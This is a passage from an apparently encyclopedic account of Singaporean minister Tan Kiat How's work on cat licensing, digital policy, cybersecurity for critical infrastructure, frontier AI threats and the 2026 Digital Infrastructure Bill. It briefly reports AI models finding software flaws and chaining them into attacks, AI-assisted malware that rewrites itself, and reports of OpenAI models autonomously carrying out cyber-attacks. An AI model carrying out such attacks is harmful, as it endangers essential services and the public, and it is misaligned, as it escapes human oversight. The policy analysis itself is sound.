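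Tan announced the final version of the cat licensing scheme on 11 May 2024, in another *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Pets' Day Out* (2024), and it took effect that September. First-time licence applicants had to take an online course in pet ownership. Low-income households could have their cats sterilised and microchipped free of charge. According to The Star's *Cat licensing scheme to kick in on Sept 1 in Singapore* (2024), owners had two years to comply before keeping an unlicensed cat became an offence on 1 September 2026, and breaking the licence conditions carried a fine of up to S$5,000.

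Tan announced the cat management policy at every stage and was the politician accountable for it, but he did not devise it alone. The Cat Welfare Society's *CWS Views on the AVS Proposed Cat Management Framework, 12 December 2023* (2023) credits the Animal and Veterinary Service with developing the framework. The society had campaigned for the change for more than ten years and had surveyed residents door to door about cats in flats.

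Some critics wanted the government to go further and make sterilisation compulsory. According to Tushara's *Over 24,000 pet cats licensed since Sept; 97% of them sterilised*, Tan reported in February 2025 that owners had licensed more than 24,000 cats in about five months, and that 97 per cent of these were sterilised. He called this "very good progress". The high rate does not necessarily make compulsion unnecessary, because people who register a cat long before they have to are probably the most careful owners, and the critics were presumably more worried about the others.

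### Small firms, public feedback and online safety

At MCI and then MDDI, Tan has concentrated on helping businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, to digitalise, according to Singapore International Cyber Week. He did similar work at IMDA, where SMEs Go Digital began in his first months. Official biographies also credit him with leading a "Digital Economy Blueprint", almost certainly the Digital Enterprise Blueprint of May 2024, a plan to help smaller firms use AI tools, protect themselves better against cyber-attacks and train their staff. The government had spent years persuading firms to adopt basic software before the blueprint moved on to AI. IMDA carries out much of this work, so Tan is now politically responsible for the kind of programme he used to manage.

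He also chairs the National Translation Committee, which works on the quality of official translations. Singapore has four official languages, so a bad translation can keep people from understanding a policy that affects them. He had encountered a similar problem at the Pioneer Generation Office, with residents who spoke mainly Chinese dialects.

Chairman of REACH is the only post Tan has held since his first day in government. The agency gathers public opinion on national issues for the whole government and passes it to ministries. He took over from Sam Tan, a Minister of State who was retiring. Having a politician from the governing party as chairman gives REACH direct access to ministers, but it may also make some critics of the government less willing to speak frankly. REACH cannot make ministries act on the feedback it collects.

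Tan was a Senior Minister of State at the ministry when Parliament passed an online safety law in November 2022, but the bill was Teo's and she took it through Parliament. The law lets IMDA order social media services to block the worst content for users in Singapore, such as posts that encourage suicide or terrorism. IMDA can also hold the largest services to a code of practice and fine them for breaking it.

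### Health

Tan and Koh Poh Koon both became Senior Ministers of State for Health under Ong on 23 May 2025, after Lawrence Wong, who had become prime minister a year earlier, won his first general election. Tan had some relevant experience, having founded what is now the ministry's Silver Generation Office and ruled on the SingHealth data breach. His work at the two ministries overlaps on hospital computer systems, and he also works on cybersecurity at MDDI.

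## Cybersecurity, frontier AI and data centre regulation in 2025 and 2026

### Help for companies facing state-backed hackers

Private companies run most of Singapore's essential services, and some of the hackers they face work for foreign states. Tan devoted much of his speech in the budget debate of 2 March 2026 to this mismatch. The computer systems behind services such as power, banking and transport are known as critical information infrastructure (CII). Singapore law requires their owners to meet cybersecurity standards, pay outsiders to audit and test their defences, and send the reports to CSA, the national cybersecurity agency. Tan said that regulation and compliance "can only go so far".

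The hacking group UNC3886 had recently shown why by breaking into the networks of Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba (the new name of TPG's Singapore business), all of which Tan had regulated at IMDA. Singapore assigned more than 100 cyber defenders to the attack, its largest coordinated response to a cyber incident, according to Computer Weekly's *CSA*. Specialists call such groups advanced persistent threats (APTs) because they have the skill and money to stay hidden in a network for a long time.

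Tan had spent the previous year visiting the CII sectors. One company's head of information security told him it was like bringing "a knife to a gun fight". The government therefore decided to share selected classified intelligence with CII companies, so that they could spot attacks sooner, and to give them its own detection systems to run alongside commercial ones. It normally keeps such resources for national security. Some companies already had the tools. Owners might have to pay to connect them, and Tan said the government would consider helping with the cost.

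The reasoning is sound, because a train operator can't match a foreign intelligence service and most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on the public. Tan admitted that some intrusions would still go undetected. He did not say how well the tools had worked so far, or how much of a company's network the government could see through them. The government has good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but withholding them makes the programme hard to judge from outside.

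CSA was also considering extending its standards to ordinary systems that connect to critical ones, because attackers use the weaker system as a way in, much as the SingHealth attackers had started from a single workstation. It wanted to review defences on site with the owners as well as read auditors' reports. CSA and IMDA planned to raise the minimum security standard for home routers. Attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore in 2025, including baby monitors.

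### "Step jump" or "continuum"

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software by itself and chain them into working attacks. It gave only a limited set of partners access. On 17 April, in his *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference* (2026), Tan said experts agreed that these developments were "a step jump in the threat landscape". He said attackers with little skill would be able to mount sophisticated attacks, and the time to fix a flaw might shrink from days to minutes. He added that old or obscure systems were losing the protection they had when few people knew how to break into them.

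Eighteen days later, on 5 May, he told Parliament that the advances were "part of a continuum rather than a step change" (MDDI, 2026). His reasons were that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and was more widely available, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months.

The two statements largely agree in substance. Even in April, Tan said that Mythos did not yet create fundamentally new kinds of attack, and in May he still described attacks as faster, easier to scale and significantly more sophisticated. Both times he was most concerned about the shrinking time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and he wanted faster patching, constant monitoring, defensive use of AI and boards that took responsibility.

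Between April and May, Tan changed his view of how big the break with the past had been. The two positions can be reconciled, since a model's abilities can grow steadily while the danger jumps, for instance when an amateur becomes able to run an expert's attack, but Tan did not make that argument. In April he was reporting what experts thought, though he gave no hint that he disagreed. His first reason in May is weaker than it looks. If GPT-5.5 could match Mythos, then Mythos was not unique, but both might have been a large jump from earlier models.

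Tan's advice also became calmer. In April he said organisations needed "a fundamental rethink" of their security, while in May he said they needed to "get the fundamentals right", though with urgency. The tone of CSA's chief executive, David Koh, was closer to that of the April speech. Koh wrote to the boards of CII owners on the day of Tan's answer that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" within a month, Computer Weekly reported.

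The setting probably explains some of this. MPs had asked whether AI could threaten the financial system, and a minister answering that question has reason not to cause alarm. "Continuum" was also useful for warning companies against treating the problem as one restricted product that they could wait out. But "step jump" seems the better description of what had just happened.

### What he told Parliament in May

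The government had no access to Mythos, and Tan knew of no local bank that had it. CSA therefore had to rely on published evaluations, threat intelligence, its contacts with AI companies, and partners who had access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. But a test on the institute's simulated network can't show which Singaporean systems are vulnerable. If credible evidence of a serious risk emerged, the government would advise CII owners to patch and harden their systems, and CSA could use the Cybersecurity Act to order them to act.

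Saktiandi Supaat, a PAP MP, had asked what early-warning indicators or triggers the government was developing. Tan listed technology partners, CSA's monitoring of attacks in progress, and scans for exposed systems as sources of warning. He gave no threshold at which the government would act differently, which leaves it free to use its judgement but leaves Parliament without a stated standard to hold it to.

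Saktiandi also asked whether AI-enabled attacks could be a new class of systemic financial risk. Tan said they amplified an existing one. His answer implies that the current rules and regulators are the right ones but need to work faster. Singapore's central bank had already called in the heads of major financial institutions. Tan's view is reasonable as long as attacks still come one or a few at a time. It would be less so if AI let attackers exploit the same flaw at many banks at once, before any could patch it, a case he did not discuss.

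He asked organisations to do five things:

1. Redo their risk assessments to allow for faster attacks, on office computers and on the systems that control physical equipment.
2. Find out what they own. Most breaches, he said, begin at something nobody is managing, such as a forgotten server or a supplier's software.
3. Patch faster, and replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring and rehearsed responses.
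4. Control their own use of AI, especially where it connects to sensitive data or critical systems.
5. Use AI for defence.

Most of this is standard advice, as Tan more or less said. Finding unmanaged systems and patching quickly were worth doing before Mythos, and many organisations had not done them. On the last item, the government was contributing work of its own. It was piloting AI tools to find and fix flaws, and building some in-house to avoid depending on any single supplier. That was a sensible precaution, given that an AI company had just left Singapore off its access list. For small firms with no security staff, CSA offered guidance and a service that provides an outside security chief.

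### How the forecast has aged

Tan gave two examples of how criminals already used AI. Google had reported in 2025 on PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to query a live AI model during an attack and rewrite parts of its own code to avoid detection. In a 2024 fraud, criminals impersonated a finance chief on a deepfake video call and got an employee to transfer $25.6 million. Tan said nobody had yet seen AI agents run whole campaigns without human involvement, but that this was "a matter of time".

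Three months later, on 5 August, the PAP MP Lee Hui Ying asked about "recent reports of OpenAI models autonomously carrying out cyber-attacks". MDDI (2026) replied in writing that Tan's May answer had already addressed the matter. That answer covered the general risk and the countermeasures, but it predated the reports and relied partly on the statement that such attacks had not happened. Lee's question doesn't establish what the models did, but the ministry could have said whether it accepted the reports and whether they changed its assessment.

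The evidence from simulations is clearer. Mythos had completed the UK institute's simulated break-in by the time Tan spoke, so a model could carry out a long attack, at least in a test. This doesn't show that the same attack would work against a real company, which might notice the intrusion and respond.

Tan's forecast was therefore fairly safe as far as ability is concerned, but that does not show that anyone has yet run such a campaign against a real organisation. If the reports behind Lee Hui Ying's question described real attacks, the forecast came true within three months.

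### The Digital Infrastructure Bill

Essential services can also fail without a cyberattack. In October 2023, a cooling system failure at a Singapore data centre disrupted major banks' online services for more than 12 hours. About 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). A power surge had caused a cloud outage in February 2023, and a fire hit another data centre in September 2024. The Cybersecurity Act dealt with hacking, but no law required data centres and cloud companies to prepare for breakdowns like these.

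The government had announced plans for such a law during the budget debate of March 2024. On 24 February 2026, in his *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Launch of Singtel Digital InfraCo* (2026), Tan said it would come before Parliament later that year. He said it would be "irresponsible" to leave the matter entirely to contracts between data centres, cloud companies and their business customers, because a failure also hurts the wider economy and national security. For example, a bank and its data centre can agree on how much backup cooling to pay for without counting the losses of a shopkeeper who can't take payments when the cooling fails. Tan had made the same market-failure argument for regulation in 2017. He now used it to support legislation, a firmer conclusion than he had drawn with the voluntary AI framework.

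At the second reading on 6 October, he listed the government's earlier measures: a cloud security standard from 2013, a roadmap for greener data centres from 2024, and resilience guidelines from February 2025. He said these had improved practice but, being voluntary, could not ensure consistent results across the sector (AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026) reports the speech). The argument is convincing in principle, but the three outages support it less than they seem to. All of them happened before the 2025 guidelines came out, so they show only that the older arrangements fell short. The government had also announced the law almost a year before it published those guidelines, so it did not wait to see how well they worked.

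The bill created two licences, both from IMDA:

- The foundational digital infrastructure licence is about security and resilience. It covers data centres that serve other companies and have a critical IT load of at least 10 megawatts, meaning the maximum power they can supply to their computing equipment. It also covers cloud companies that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over three years, counting only services that rent out computing power or a platform to build software on. Licensees must protect their sites and systems, plan for disruptions and recovery, and report incidents to IMDA.
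- The data centre licence is about energy. It starts at 3 megawatts and brings in a minimum standard of power usage effectiveness (PUE), for existing data centres as well as new ones.

A large commercial data centre needs both. Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres cross the thresholds for the security licence. A company that fails to meet the cybersecurity and continuity requirements can be fined up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its Singapore turnover, whichever is higher.

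PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A perfect score is 1. At 1.25, the standard for new capacity awarded in August 2026, cooling and other overheads use a quarter as much electricity as the computers. IMDA has not yet set the figure for other data centres. The measure is useful but narrow, since it doesn't account for how much work the computers do or how many there are.

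### The debate and his replies

Nineteen MPs spoke over two days. He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party asked whether the global "arms race" to build data centres for AI compromised the ability to meet climate targets, according to CNA's *He Ting Ru on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). This was the most fundamental objection, because a more efficient sector can still use more electricity every year. Tan conceded the general point in his reply. He said PUE was "a useful starting point", and that the government also had to watch the sector's total use of power and water and was not trying to attract every megawatt it could. The real limit on growth is therefore the government's control over new capacity, which a future government could loosen without changing this law.

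Dennis Tan, also of the Workers' Party, welcomed the first law to deal specifically with data centres' electricity and water use, but he asked about exemptions for government agencies (CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026)). The question was fair because the February 2023 outage affected government services, and the data protection law already excludes government agencies. Lee's account of Tan Kiat How's replies doesn't include an answer. Dennis Tan had asked for more in February, calling for compulsory energy disclosures by large AI developers (The Online Citizen's *Dennis Tan calls for sustainable AI growth and a just green transition* (2026)).

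Neo Kok Beng, a Nominated MP (an unelected member who belongs to no party), was more concerned with the people who would run the data centres. He wanted a register of engineers and asked the government to explore accrediting their skills, according to CNA's *Neo Kok Beng on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). He also asked whether older data centres would get help to upgrade. Tan agreed that older centres would find the standards harder to meet and promised to work with operators that needed time. He did not promise new funding, though a grant for more efficient computing equipment already existed.

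Other MPs worried that the rules would send investors to neighbouring countries. Tan answered that a clear framework gives businesses certainty, but the bill provided only some of it because most of the detailed requirements were left to later regulations and codes. Two MPs asked whether households would subsidise data centres' electricity. Tan said they would not, because data centres pay commercial rates or buy on the wholesale market. This rules out a direct subsidy, but heavy demand can still raise the cost of generating power for everyone if supply doesn't keep up.

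Companies had already won some concessions during the public consultation in July. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) shows that the government dropped any immediate standard for the efficiency of computing equipment, because data centres often don't own the servers they house. Companies covered by both this law and the Cybersecurity Act would be able to report similar incidents to IMDA alone. The government made no concession on ownership, and licensees must report changes involving stakes of 5 per cent or more.

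Parliament passed the bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all MPs. The government will decide when it takes effect, and neither the ministry's consultation note nor the reports of the vote give a date. Once it takes effect, companies will have six months to apply for a licence. IMDA was still working out the detailed rules in October, so the law is most likely not yet in force.

### Media ownership

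Tan had taken another bill on IMDA's powers through Parliament that May, on behalf of Josephine Teo. According to *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading* (2026), the bill was mainly meant to align the rules for media companies with those for telecoms, which had not been done when a merger created IMDA. Anyone buying a 30 per cent stake in a key media firm would need IMDA's approval. Chin and Koh (2026) reported in *Parliament passes Bill to tighten merger rules in media sector* that the bill, passed on 7 May, also gave the regulator stronger powers to ensure fair competition.

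Andre Low of the Workers' Party warned that such broad powers could discourage investment in independent journalism and give the government more control over new media companies. Tan replied that the bill targeted anti-competitive conduct and protected consumers, and was not aimed at independent journalism (The Online Citizen's *Tan Kiat How defends IMDA Bill as Andre Low warns of impact* (2026)). His reply addressed the bill's purpose but not the effect Low had warned about. An investor in a small news site will want to know whether a later sale could be blocked, and by whom. IMDA's approval is mostly an economic decision in telecoms, but the agency also regulates media content, which gives investors in a critical publication more reason to be nervous.
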